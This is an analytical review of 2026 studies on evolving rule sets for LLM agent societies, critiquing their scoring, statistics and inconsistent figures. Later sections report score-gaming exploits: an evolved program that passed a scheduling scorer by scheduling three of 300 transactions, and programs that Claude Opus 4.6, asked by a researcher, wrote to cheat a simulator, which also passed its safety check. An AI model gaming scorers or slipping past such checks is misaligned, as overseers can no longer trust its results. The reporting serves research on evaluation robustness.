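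The search starts from deliberately bad rules that require agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. It runs for 30 iterations on three separate populations, called islands. Each island produces one new constitution per iteration, for a total of about 90, and the program averages each one's scores over two games. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each island's population migrates to the next island. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes the new constitutions and plays all six agents. A full search takes about 180 games and costs $50 to $100.

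A MAP-Elites grid is meant to keep the population varied, but its two dimensions are the number of rules and the score itself. It therefore preserves both long and short constitutions but does not separate, for example, societies whose agents talk often from those whose agents stay silent.

When the model rewrites a constitution, its prompt contains the old rules and their score, productivity and conflict rate. The prompt also includes questions about whether the rules are specific enough, whether they are in the best order of priority, and whether agents are wasting turns.

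### The winning rules

Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved constitution with three others, running ten games with each. The first, called "zero-sum", was the bad constitution from which the search started. The second, called "helpful, harmless, honest", had three short principles based on those that the AI company Anthropic uses for its models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third from a description of the game.

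| Constitution | S | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. In order of priority, and shortened here, they are:

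1. If you are carrying anything your team needs, deposit it at once.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate, to avoid elimination.
3. If you are carrying nothing your team needs and are standing on some, gather it.
4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only if you find a square with two or more needed units.
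7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent attacks you in the same turn.

The best score rose in jumps. It reached 0.254 at iteration 11, just above the score of the helpful, harmless and honest rules, and 0.517 at iteration 18. The deposit rule appeared at iteration 23. Messages and gifts then fell from 25% of actions to 0.4%, and the score reached 0.577.

Kumar and colleagues think the evolved rules won because they are specific. In one game under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, an agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information and spent its turn announcing where it had found the wood. Under the evolved rules, an agent in the same position deposits the wood without further thought. Its teammates know it will, so they can coordinate without talking. Kumar and colleagues also point out that anyone can read and edit such rules, unlike the weights of a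 trained neural network.

The case for specific rules is plausible, but the search isn't independent evidence for it. At every rewriting step, the model was prompted to consider specificity, priorities and wasted turns, and the winning constitution is specific, strictly ordered and sparing with turns. Repeating the search with a neutral prompt would help show whether these features spread because they scored well or because the model kept adding them in response to the prompt.

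Not every search worked. Three searches with a single island ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. In the worst of them, agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and gifts, and this did not improve as the search went on. Two searches with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530. An earlier attempt with five islands moved half of each population at every migration, and the islands soon converged on similar rules. Some individual constitutions also failed. Agents under "Altruistic Helper" passed resources to one another instead of depositing them and scored 0.22, and agents under "Aggressive Defender" ended up in all-out conflict and scored 0.05.

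Kumar and colleagues conclude that several islands help a search escape local optima. That may be right, but five searches are too few to establish it, and the searches differed in size. According to the published pseudocode, a single island tries about 30 constitutions in 30 iterations, and three islands try about 90. The second three-island search stopped after 11 iterations, or about 33 constitutions, and reached 0.530, slightly below the best single-island result from about 30. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) finds that too few runs are a common weakness in research on LLM-driven evolution, where researchers usually rank methods on one to three runs each.

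### What the score rewards

Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed". This is hard to accept for the ban on attacks, at least, because the score penalises conflict directly. The first ten attacks or thefts each lower the score by 0.02, and later ones don't lower it further. A unit of wood adds 1/150 to one of the two projects and therefore 1/600 to the score, so one theft cancels the gain from 12 units. The model that rewrote the rules also received the conflict rate after each trial.

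The designers therefore chose peace when they wrote the formula, and the search found wording that produced it. The seventh rule ends with "Minimizing conflict protects score." A reader can see from this why the rule suited the search, but the agents get no reason to follow it that would still apply if the formula changed.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether their ranking depends on the exact weights. In all 27 combinations they tried, the evolved rules ranked above the helpful, harmless and honest ones, which ranked above the zero-sum ones. But every combination penalised conflict, and ranking finished constitutions under new weights doesn't show what a search would have produced under them. If the formula had ignored theft, the search might have kept rules that allow it, or it might have removed them anyway because theft wasted too many turns. A search with the conflict weight set to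 zero would show which, for about $100.

Read literally, the exception for self-defence never applies, because all the agents choose their actions at the same moment and an agent can't know that another is attacking it in the same turn. Agents might interpret the exception more loosely and retaliate on the next turn, but no agent attacked another under the evolved constitution, so the games provide no evidence of whether they would. Like the norm in Hjelmblom's search that could never apply, the clause survived because it didn't lower the score.

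The survival term did less than its designers intended. They included it to protect the worst-off agents, but the Overseer removes four agents whatever the rules are. In any group whose agents don't kill one another, two survive and the term adds exactly 0.1. The score of a peaceful group is then

S = 0.1 + 0.5P

and the search is simply maximising how much the group deposits. Kumar and colleagues reject total deposits as a measure, partly because it would be satisfied if one agent did all the work while the others did nothing. Among peaceful groups, their own score has the same gap. They also define a successful society as one that completes both projects and has a survivor from each team, and the formula contains neither condition. A group with 91% productivity and two survivors from the same team would get the same 0.556.

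The most striking result is that the evolved society sends almost no messages. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that predictable behaviour coordinates a group better than talk does. In their game, though, an agent that sends a message cannot gather, move or deposit in that turn. A group that uses 62% of its actions on messages and gifts has only 38% left for everything else, however useful the messages are. The silence norm may therefore have evolved because messages take up turns in this simulator.

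If so, searches in games with free messages should produce different rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) applied the same method to two other games. In a trading game, agents can send messages in addition to their main action, and the evolved rules require every trader to broadcast each round what it needs and what it can spare. In a public goods game, each player decides how many of ten tokens to put into a shared pool, and the evolved rules require players to announce each round that they will contribute all ten. It is less clear whether messages are free in the public goods game, but they can't replace a contribution, because players must make one every round.

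This supports, with some reservations, the view that silence is an artefact. Groups with the evolved trading rules scored 0.438 on average, and groups with no constitution scored about 0.429, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rules may include a duty to broadcast because the model tends to write such rules, not because broadcasting helped anyone trade.

Niranjani and colleagues also ran a version of the grid game in which agents can send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. The evolved constitution they report for it still discourages broadcasts, even though a message no longer takes the place of an action. It would be risky to count this as a second, independent discovery that silence is useful, because the seven rules have the same names, the same order and almost the same wording as those in the first paper, although Niranjani and colleagues describe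 a search that began with a blank constitution. Agents in this version also have standing instructions to put gathering and depositing ahead of communication, so an evolved rule that does the same adds little.

One simple experiment is missing. It would rerun the original search from the same starting point, change only the penalty for sending a message, and test whether the rule about broadcasts changes too.

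### Figures that do not reconcile

The ten games behind the winning constitution's final score of 0.556 include the two from the search, which averaged 0.577. The average of the eight new ones is therefore

(10 × 0.556 − 2 × 0.577) / 8 ≈ 0.551

A drop of 0.026 is consistent with the optimizer's curse. It is much smaller than the evolved rules' lead of about 0.3 over the helpful, harmless and honest rules, so lucky games don't explain why the evolved rules came first. But the new games repeated the same task. Kumar and colleagues list a single random seed for the grid and report no trial with another map, more agents or a different model, so none of the ten games is a held-out test. In a later experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, evolved rules for the public goods game went from best to worst when the pay-offs changed.

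The productivity figures have a more serious problem. Six agents act during the first ten turns, five during the next ten, then four, then three. The number of turns available to all agents together is at most

10 × (6 + 5 + 4 + 3) = 180

According to the description of the game, an agent gathers one unit per turn. A group could therefore collect at most 180 units, even if its agents spent every turn gathering and none moving or depositing. The two projects need 150 + 120 + 30 = 300 units. That limits productivity to 60% and the score to 0.4, yet the evolved constitution has a reported productivity of 91%, or about 273 units.

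The real limit should be much lower. An agent that follows the first rule gathers in one turn and deposits in the next, so a group could deliver at most 90 units, or 30%. Kumar and colleagues don't say how they combine stone and gems into one figure for the Market team. If the full amounts of stone and gems each counted for half of that project, the scarce gems would be worth more, and a group that spent every turn gathering could reach about 71%. A group could not reach 91% under any reading of the published rules.

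The helpful, harmless and honest groups also exceed their limit. About 45 of their 180 turns (24.8%) went to productive actions, which include walking to the resources, but their productivity of 30% would require 90 units.

The counts of individual actions don't fit either. Under the evolved rules, each agent gathered 15.3 times and deposited 18.3 times on average. For six agents, that is about 92 gathering turns and 110 depositing turns, or 202 turns in a game that has only 180. The agents also deposited more often than they gathered, though nobody stole anything and gifts only move existing resources. At one unit per turn, 92 gathering turns would supply about 31% of what the projects need.

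Several other figures conflict with one another:

- The zero-sum groups have a productivity of 26% in the main results and 2% in the history of the winning search. They made 0.3 deposits per agent, or about two in a whole game, which fits the lower figure much better.
- The first single-island search has a final score of 0.364 in one place and 0.18 in another.
- The highest of the ten scores for the evolved constitution is supposedly 0.570. Two of those ten games averaged 0.577, so at least one of them must have scored higher than that.
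- Agents under the helpful, harmless and honest rules spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and gifts according to one table, and between 42% and 45% in every phase of the game according to another.
- The description of the game for Claude allows an agent to carry one resource at a time, but the specification of the environment sets no limit.

Small differences between tables are common in research papers, and some of these may come from different sets of games. The gap between 180 and 273 units is different, because it is a conflict between the game's rules and its main result. In their ICML summary, Kumar and colleagues repeat the improvements of 123% over the helpful, harmless and honest rules and 67% over Claude's, and mention no correction. They promised to release the code on publication, but no public release seems to have appeared, and readers can't tell from the text alone which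 figures are wrong.

The order of the four constitutions may still be right, provided that all of them were tested in the same program. It makes sense that agents who deposit promptly deliver more than agents who spend most of their turns talking. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain, and so is the claim that the evolved rules score 96% of the maximum. We also can't tell whether part of the winning rules' score comes from a fault in the simulator. In the robot cases, people found such faults by watching what the winners did. Here, a reader would have to check the log of a winning game to see where the units came from.

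### Whether the search needed evolution

Kumar and colleagues conclude from Claude's score of 0.332 that one-shot design can't match evolution. But they compared a single draft with the best of about 90 candidates, most of which built on earlier ones using feedback. It would be fairer to ask Claude for 90 drafts, try each in two games, and retest the best.

Claude also had less information. Kumar and colleagues write that it knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't include the formula for S. They told it the game had no explicit winner and asked for four to six rules "that will guide agent behavior", while the evolved constitution has seven. A designer who doesn't know that only deposits and violence affect the score could reasonably encourage communication within the team, as Claude did. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 therefore combines the effects of more attempts, feedback,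 knowledge of the score and a looser limit on length, so we can't say how much evolution contributed.

The original study also did not test a group without a constitution. In the 80-turn version that Niranjani and colleagues ran, groups without one fought more and averaged 62% productivity, compared with 92% for groups with the evolved rules. If those figures are sound, the rules help, but the agents were fairly capable without any constitution.

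Nobody has yet compared evolution with repeated drafting for norms, but researchers have done so for computer programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks in mathematics and computer systems. They compared these methods with independent sampling, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone and the best one is kept. Each new candidate in an evolutionary run uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the prompt also contains earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, where further changes to a good solution kept improving it.

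One of evolution's largest apparent gains over independent sampling came from an exploit. On a task that requires a program to schedule 300 database transactions, an evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only three, which the scorer accepted. When Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this exploit. A comparison between search methods can therefore favour the one that is better at finding faults in the scoring.

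The results also depend on the model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat independent sampling by 30% on average across the three systems tasks, and by more than 50% on one of them. Oved and colleagues add that evolution was still improving when their comparison ended, while sampling had almost levelled off on most tasks. Independent sampling is a strong alternative, but how close it comes to evolution has to be measured for each task.

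The difference in token cost would matter less for norms. A model can write a constitution in one call, but testing it in two games takes up to 360 calls, one for each agent's turn. Almost all the money is spent on testing, so 90 independent drafts would cost nearly as much as 90 evolved ones, and the relevant comparison is between equal numbers of candidates. In Oved and colleagues' main experiment, evolution's average lead with equal numbers of candidates was 9%, only slightly more than the 7% with equal tokens.

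*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides a closer parallel to norm search. It examines searches for "scaffolds", which are fixed sequences of model calls for answering a question. As with constitutions, testing a scaffold is expensive and its score varies from run to run. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on competition mathematics, measured three times. On a new set of problems, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, while that of a simple hand-designed method fell by about 5%. The simple method, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, beat every scaffold the searches had chosen. Gideoni and colleagues found no clear difference between the leading evolutionary method and independent sampling.

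To reduce the role of luck, Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which every candidate gets a short test and only the top 20% or so get a longer one. With this change, and a comparison less sensitive to occasional lucky runs, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as the majority vote. In Kumar and colleagues' search, a cascade would mean testing the best 18 of the 90 constitutions in several more games before choosing a winner.

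They also found that hints in the prompt can matter more than the search method. One evolutionary system matched the best known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs when its prompt contained expert advice, and in one of three without it. The questions about specificity and wasted turns in the constitution experiment are hints of this kind, and Claude's prompt did not include them.

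The best score among a growing number of independent drafts rises in jumps and never falls, so the steady rise from 0.104 to 0.577 does not by itself show that the constitutions improved by building on one another. To show that evolution contributed, one would need to plot the best scores from evolution and from independent drafts side by side.

### Learning rules from labelled examples

Another project with a similar name avoids several of these difficulties by taking on an easier problem. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes "multi-agent constitution learning", in which several agents write the rules for a single model. That model's main task is to mark private information in legal, medical and financial documents.

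One agent applies the current rules to a batch of documents, and the program compares its answers with labels in the dataset. A second agent looks at the mistakes and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and two others write the new text. The program keeps a change only if it improves the result on that batch. Each field has 160 documents for learning, 16 for choosing the best constitution and 16 for the final test. With equal numbers of trials, MAC did better than two existing prompt-optimisation methods in eight of nine combinations of field and model size. The exception was the smallest model on medical documents. The margins are often large, but with only 16 test documents, they could be partly due to chance.

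The labels make it harder for a bad rule to score well. A rule that marks everything as private loses points for false alarms, and one that marks nothing loses points for omissions. But Thareja and colleagues warn that if the measure is noisy or differs from the real goal, their method may learn rules that raise the score without doing the job better.

A society of agents has no list of correct histories to compare with, so designers have to use a formula such as S, and anything the formula leaves out goes unmeasured. They could still copy the division of the data, using one group of maps to improve the rules, a second to choose the winner, and a third, never used for selection, to measure how good the winner is.

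## What happens to evolved rules when incentives change

Kumar and colleagues retested their winning constitution only in the game that had produced it. Niranjani and colleagues evolved rules for a game about sharing money, then changed one number in the game and applied the same rules again. This is the most direct test so far of whether evolved norms are brittle.

### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

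The study uses three games, each with six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B: an 80-turn version of the grid-world, a 40-round public goods game, and a 40-round trading game in which each agent must barter for the goods it needs. All three keep the Overseer's regular eliminations.

Niranjani and colleagues compared three kinds of group. Some had no constitution. Others wrote their own during the game, starting from a blank page. Every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, and a simple majority adopted them. (The program has a debate stage, but the team switched it off, so agents voted without discussion.) The remaining groups received a constitution from a search of 30 iterations and could not change it. Each kind of group played each game ten times, with these average Stability Scores:

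| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules won clearly in the first two games, but they had two advantages. Evolved groups had finished rules from the first turn, and the search prompt contained the scoring formula, which was missing from the printed prompts for voters.

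In trading, no difference was statistically significant. With ten games per group, the evolved rules could have changed scores by anything from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.05. Niranjani and colleagues argue that bargaining has no generally good rule, since the right offer depends on what the other trader wants. The search may also have been too noisy to find such a rule, even if one exists. It tested each candidate in a single game, and one constitution's trading scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 0.047. If 30 candidates were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.09 above its true average by luck, which is ten times the evolved rules' final lead.

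### Changing the multiplier

In each round of the public goods game, a player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the surviving players. With m = 1.5 and six players who all contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens. If one of them keeps its 10 tokens, it ends the round with 22.5 and the others end with 12.5 each. Each player therefore gains by keeping its tokens, even though the group earns more when everyone contributes. A player can also spend a token to take 3 from someone else. The Overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds.

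The search ran at m = 1.5 and produced three rules, which in short are:

1. Contribute 10 tokens every round.
2. If a player contributed less than 10 in the last round, punish it with one token, and never spend more than one token a round on punishment.
3. Announce each round that you will contribute 10.

The team then ran new games at m = 1.5, 1 and 0.75 with these rules unchanged. At 0.75, contributing 10 tokens returns only 7.5 to the group, so everyone is better off if nobody contributes. The evolved rules now scored 0.477, below the voted rules (0.536) and no constitution at all (0.513).

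The evolved rules' productivity score barely changed, rising slightly from 0.470, because the benchmark it is measured against fell too. The study divides the average player's wealth by what a player would have earned if everyone had contributed everything and survived all 40 rounds. That benchmark is 10m tokens per round, or 600 tokens per game at m = 1.5 and 300 at m = 0.75. A group that keeps contributing everything also earns half as much as before, so its score stays the same.

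The definitions also explain why the evolved rules score close to 0.475 at every multiplier. Niranjani and colleagues give the maximum as about 0.6, but a short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a lower ceiling for a group that always contributes everything. The eliminations leave 180 player-rounds out of a possible 240, so

P = 180/240 = 0.75

S = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 2/6 = 0.475

At m = 0.75, a group can beat this ceiling by contributing nothing. Each player then keeps 10 tokens a round and the yardstick is 7.5, so productivity rises to 0.75 × 10/7.5 = 1 and the score rises to 0.6.

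The evolved groups' average wealth, converted back into tokens, fell by about half, from 444 to 226 per player. Anyone who monitored only the score would have seen a small improvement.

### Whether the voted rules adapted

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules follow the incentives because the voters know the multiplier they are playing under. Readers can check this conclusion against the published results, starting with the games at m = 1.

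At m = 1, each contributed token returns one token to the group, so contributions can't change the group's total wealth. Only punishment changes it, because each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens (the punisher's 1 and the target's 3). Without punishment, every group should have a productivity of 0.75, but groups with no constitution averaged 0.654. The gap is 231 tokens per game, which is what about 58 tokens spent on punishment would destroy.

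The paper's tables report zero punishment in every public goods game, but the groups without a constitution score lower than they would with no punishment, by the amount that 58 tokens of punishment would subtract. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, all 20 scores that the paper gives at m = 1 for groups with voted rules or none, so the reported zero is almost certainly a mistake for these groups.

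At the other multipliers, the score gives the number of punishment tokens x, and the group's total wealth then gives the number of contributed tokens T:

total wealth = 1,800 + (m − 1)T − 4x

The last three columns below are calculated this way from the published productivity and scores. Rounding could shift the share contributed by a percentage point or two.

| m | Rules | S | Wealth per player | Share of tokens contributed | Punishment tokens per game |
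|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | 284 | 14% | 55 |
| 1.5 | Voted | 0.380 | 338 | 34% | 20 |
| 1.5 | Evolved | 0.470 | 444 | 96% | 0–3 |
| 1 | None | 0.422 | 261 | unknown | 58 |
| 1 | Voted | 0.465 | 292 | unknown | 11 |
| 1 | Evolved | 0.475 | 300 | unknown | about 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 251 | 1% | 72 |
| 0.75 | Voted | 0.536 | 263 | 35% | 16 |
| 0.75 | Evolved | 0.477 | 226 | 98% | about 0 |

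Groups with voted rules contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing helped the group or harmed it. At m = 0.75, they did better than groups without rules because they punished less, which saved more than their extra contributions cost. These figures show no sign that voters adjusted their rules to the multiplier. The voted rules did less damage when contributing harmed the group because they were more moderate than "contribute 10 tokens every round".

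### How brittle the evolved rules are

Lowering m from 1.5 to 0.75 reduced average wealth by 49% under the evolved rules, compared with 22% under voted rules and 12% with no constitution. Whether this makes the evolved rules brittle is debatable. A norm only has to work in the situations it is meant for, and a game in which contributing harms everyone is barely a public goods game, but a rule for a real shared fund would need to cover the possibility that the fund starts losing money.

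Common sense did not stop the language models from following the evolved rules at a loss, despite the hope mentioned earlier. The evolved groups put in 98% of their tokens and lost a quarter of each token they contributed, even though the standard instructions for the game state the multiplier and show each player its wealth. The instructions list the constitution under "behavioral guidelines", and in the grid-world they also require agents to follow it. A model that gave such guidelines less weight might have stopped contributing, which would have made the same rules look less brittle. Niranjani and colleagues tested only one model and changed only one parameter.

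The experiment also can't show that evolved rules are more brittle than human-written ones, because it included no fixed rule written by a person. Someone asked for advice on the game at m = 1.5 might well have written "contribute everything" too. A rule like "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, otherwise keep everything" would have avoided the problem, but the extra condition gives no advantage in a search where every trial uses m = 1.5.

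Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, evolved separate constitutions for a team of cooperators and a team of free-riders at multipliers of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. Both teams ended with scores near 0.78 in all four cases. But each search started afresh at its own multiplier, and none used a multiplier below 1. The result therefore shows that the search can be repeated under new conditions, but not whether rules evolved at one multiplier would survive a change to another.

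### A punishment rule that hardly anyone used

Niranjani and colleagues write in their abstract that evolution "reliably discovers" costly punishment, while voting agents never proposed it in 30 games. They think this explains much of the difference in performance.

"Discovers" is generous, because the search prompt already included an explanation of free-riding, a list of available actions with punishment among them, and what an agent gives up to punish. The model that rated the candidates had a separate prompt, which included the question of whether the rules helped to resist free-riding. "Reliably" is also hard to support, since the punishment rule appears in only one of the three evolved constitutions printed in the paper.

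The evolved groups also barely used the rule. Their figures are consistent with no punishment, or at most a few tokens per game. This was partly because nearly everyone contributed everything, but agents seem to have ignored the rule even when it applied. In one game at m = 1.5, productivity was only 0.709, so players held back between 10% and 16% of their tokens. The rule required the others to punish whenever a player held back, but the score is consistent with at most about 15 punishment tokens in the whole game.

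A rule can work without being used if the threat is enough, but the threat is only credible if enough players would carry it out. With six players at m = 1.5, a free-rider gains 7.5 tokens in a round and loses 3 for each player who punishes it, so at least three of the other five must punish to make free-riding a loss. Even then, the free-rider finishes the round with 13.5 tokens, more than anyone else, which makes it the least likely to be eliminated. Four players must punish it to make it the poorest. Running the same games without the second rule would show whether the threat mattered. If contributions stayed at 96%, the first rule was enough to sustain them by itself.

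Selection can't improve a rule that never affects the score. Suppose the second rule told players to punish whoever had the highest number, or to take three tokens from anyone who asked a question. As long as everyone contributed 10 tokens and nobody punished, the constitution would score the same. Vengefulness drifted for this reason in Axelrod's game once nobody cheated. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, describe sets of equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that don't arise, and argue that small disturbances can decide which of these sets are stable. In biology, *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* similarly finds weaker traces of selection in genes that an organism uses only in one part of its life cycle, presumably because they have no effect in most generations.

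A harmful norm could stay in a constitution in the same way, without anyone trying to hide it. It would go unnoticed until a free-rider, newcomer or attack triggered it. Retesting the constitution in more games of the same kind wouldn't help, because the situation that triggers the norm would still not come up. Someone has to create that situation on purpose, for example by adding a scripted player that contributes nothing.

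This rule might not work when triggered. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a public goods game with 20 tokens a round. The option to punish lowered the models' contributions in the last round by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12. At three of the six sizes, the players who contributed more received more punishment. These models are smaller and older than GPT-OSS-120B, and nobody had told them whom to punish. But the groups without a constitution in the multiplier experiment fit the same pattern, punishing the most and contributing the least.

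The original games also never tested the grid-world constitution's rule against attacking except in self-defence. *Constitutional Arms Races* later put agents under that constitution on a larger map with a hostile team. A 30-generation search found no rules that let the hostile team outscore them. But a hand-written program of about 20 lines, which walked up to the nearest opponent and attacked, killed all of the constitution's agents by turn 8. A failed search for an attack is therefore poor evidence that no simple attack exists.

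### Why the voters didn't choose punishment

Niranjani and colleagues call the voters' omission "structural". They think a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, and that this reluctance doesn't constrain an outside optimiser.

Their own data suggest a different explanation. In 29 of the 30 games, the voters did adopt penalties, such as cutting the share of anyone who contributed too little, but they assigned no agent to carry them out. Under one rule, shortfalls were to be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the program adjusts them. The voters seem to have assumed that some authority would enforce whatever they passed. The printed prompt for proposals doesn't list the actions available in the game, so voters reading it wouldn't have been reminded that they had to enforce the rules themselves.

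The count of 30 also overstates the evidence. Traders have no punishment action, and the nearest equivalents in the grid-world are attack and theft. That leaves ten public goods games in the main comparison. None of the ten produced a written rule about punishment, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four. The players in these games did punish one another, according to the calculation above, even though they didn't write it down as a rule.

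In other experiments, some language models preferred groups with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let models choose in every round between a group that allows sanctions (rewards and punishments) and one that doesn't. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time, though they handed out many more rewards than punishments. OpenAI's o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time, so the preference depends on the model.

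In *Who to punish?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2009), groups of people voted on whom members could punish in a public goods game, and they were also reluctant to allow any punishment at first. Over a series of votes they moved towards allowing it for low contributors only, and the groups that did so cooperated unusually well. No group in 160 votes allowed unrestricted punishment. The language-model groups had four votes per public goods game and started each new game from scratch, so they had little chance to learn the same lesson.

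### Letting agents amend evolved rules

Niranjani and colleagues propose combining the two methods but haven't tested this. A search would supply the first version of the constitution, and the agents it governs would amend it as conditions change. Systems with some of the necessary parts already exist. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), for instance, describes teams of agents that review their own work, then add rules to a shared constitution file and remove those that no longer apply.

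The proposal depends on agents noticing that an inherited rule has become harmful and voting to repeal it. The multiplier experiment gives little reason to expect this, because voters contributed a third of their tokens at m = 0.75, when they should have contributed none. They might do better with an existing rule to criticise, particularly if they could see how much wealth the group was losing. A summary based on the Stability Score would not show this loss, because the score stays near 0.475 under the evolved rules whatever the multiplier is. Amendment also lets agents exploit the rules in a new way, since a majority could rewrite them to benefit itself and harm the rest.

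The experiment would be easy to run. Six agents would start at m = 0.75 under the three evolved rules and vote every ten rounds. The main result would be how many tokens they lose before they repeal the first rule.

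## Experiments in which AI models exploit social rules and social simulators

The agents in the constitution experiments mostly followed their rules, even when this lost them money, and nobody rewarded them for finding gaps in the rules. In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave language models a reason to look for such gaps. They asked one model to find faults in a simulated society, and trained others to score as highly as possible under written regulations.

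### Two games and four measures of welfare

In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs that control ten agents in two grid games, each lasting 1,000 steps. In Gathering, agents collect apples, which grow back after 25 steps, and can knock a rival out for 25 steps by hitting it twice with a beam. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent gains one point for each apple and loses one each time it tries to remove waste from the river, so every agent does better if the others do the cleaning.

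All ten agents run the same program, though it can give them different jobs. The model writes a first version, receives the program's results from five games, and rewrites it three times. This is simpler than an evolutionary search because it keeps no population of candidates.

Four measures describe how the group fares. Let R_i be the total reward of agent i, N the number of agents and H the number of steps. Efficiency is the group's reward per step:

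efficiency = ΣR_i / H

Equality compares every agent with every other:

equality = 1 − Σ|R_i − R_j| / (2N × ΣR_i)

Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. If two agents earn 10 and 0, it is 0.5, and it can fall below zero when some agents end with a loss. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady collecting gives about 500, and a group that takes most of its apples early scores lower. Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step, which is 10 if nobody is ever knocked out.

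The study mainly tested whether seeing these measures helps the model. The model was always told to maximise each agent's reward, but in some runs it saw only the average reward per agent, and in others it also saw the four measures. Seeing the measures never lowered average efficiency and helped most in Cleanup. There, efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One program written with the measures sent up to seven agents to clean when the river was dirty, while one written without them never sent more than four. Gemini's efficiency gain is large but uncertain, because each average covers three runs and the ranges overlap (1.44 to 3.49 with the measures, 1.16 to 2.57 without).

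### Exploits on request

Gallego reports no exploits in these ordinary runs. The runs produced roughly 100 programs, which is too few to rule out an exploit rate of up to about 3%.

Gallego then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the simulator and write programs that cheat. Without further guidance, it wrote five that worked, and all of them passed the safety check that screened every program. The programs changed the simulated world directly instead of using the permitted moves. Two altered the agents, changing either the cheater's own position or the rivals' ability to act. The other three altered the conditions that determine the number of apples.

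In the test, one agent cheated while the other nine played normally. When the rivals had been cleaning the river, disabling them left nobody to clean it, and the cheater earned 103 points, compared with 104 for honest play. The program that altered the supply of apples earned 999, close to the maximum of one apple per step.

That program also raised the welfare of the whole group. When it played with nine agents that only collect apples and never clean, efficiency reached 5.99, more than twice the best average from the ordinary runs. This corresponds to 5,990 points per game for the group, of which the cheater earned 999 and the other nine about 555 each. In a group of ten such apple collectors without a cheater, each earns about 10.

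A search scored on welfare would therefore discard a program that disables useful neighbours, because the group does worse. It would keep the program that alters the apple supply and rank it above every legitimate solution. Adding a term to the score to protect the other agents wouldn't prevent this, because they gain too. New maps wouldn't prevent it either, because the exploit doesn't depend on the layout, just as box surfing worked in every arrangement of walls. But in a setting where apples really depend on a clean river, the same group would have only agents that never clean it.

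How far this applies to norms depends on how they take effect. The constitutions that Kumar and colleagues evolved are text, and the agents that follow them can only choose from a fixed list of actions. A rule in that setup could not alter the simulated world directly. It could only exploit a bug that ordinary actions can trigger, like the faulty log counter in the wood game. Norms written as code can go wrong in more ways, particularly if the code can access the simulator's own data.

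### A better score without a bug

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) added an outer search to the same games. Claude Opus 4.6 could rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model used, and it kept the changes that raised a welfare score. To prevent exploits, Gallego put the simulator and the evaluation beyond Claude's control. Gallego also inspected the final set-ups of all 12 runs and found no gaming. In Cleanup, efficiency without exploits rose to between 3.1 and 3.2, still little more than half of 5.99.

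The results were still unfair. In the four runs scored on efficiency, the worst-off agent finished about 200 points below zero, because the programs made some agents clean permanently while others ate. The efficiency score did not reward sharing the work, and none of these runs introduced a way to do it. All four runs scored on the reward of the worst-off agent did, most of them by having the agents take turns. With Gemini, the worst-off agent then earned 290 points, and efficiency fell only from 3.20 to 3.16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency fell more, from 3.12 to 2.57.

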